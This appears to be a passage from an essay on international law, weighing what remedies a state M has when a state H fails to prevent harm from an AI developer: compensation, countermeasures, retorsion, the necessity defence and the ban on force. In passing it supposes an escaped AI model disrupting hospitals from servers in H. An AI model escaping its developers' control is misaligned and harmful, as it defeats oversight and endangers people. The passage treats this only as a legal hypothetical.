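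Compensation is harder to obtain when the wrong is a failure to prevent harm. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded Bosnia no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. H would make the same argument about an inspection that never took place. M's best answer would be to point to a specific and well-known mistake, such as an open internet connection that any competent inspector would have found.

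If H refuses to comply, M may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally breach its own obligations to H. It might suspend tariff concessions or stop honouring an agreement on patents. The 2001 articles allow only an injured state to do this, and only to make H comply. M must first call on H to comply and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and consistent with fundamental human rights. If a tribunal later finds that H had done nothing wrong, M will itself have broken the law, and that risk is considerable because the human rights duty is so contested.

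M has safer options that do not depend on proving a breach. It can refuse to buy from the developer, deny it a licence to operate or recall an ambassador, as long as no treaty forbids these steps. A large market such as the European Union could put real pressure on a developer this way, but a small state probably could not.

M might be able to stop an escaped model only by breaking into servers in H. The usual justification would be necessity, a narrow defence for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The Commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and nobody protested. M would have a reasonable case if hospitals were failing and H did not respond, but not if H was already shutting the servers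 down.

Necessity cannot justify the use of force against H. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, which the United States and China can each veto. A laboratory accident is not an armed attack. Human rights violations do not create an exception either. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that force "could not be the appropriate method" for making a state respect human rights. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future danger, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. If M bombed the laboratory, its pilots would kill people in H, and M would have to answer for a violation of the right to life that is much easier to prove than the one it alleged.
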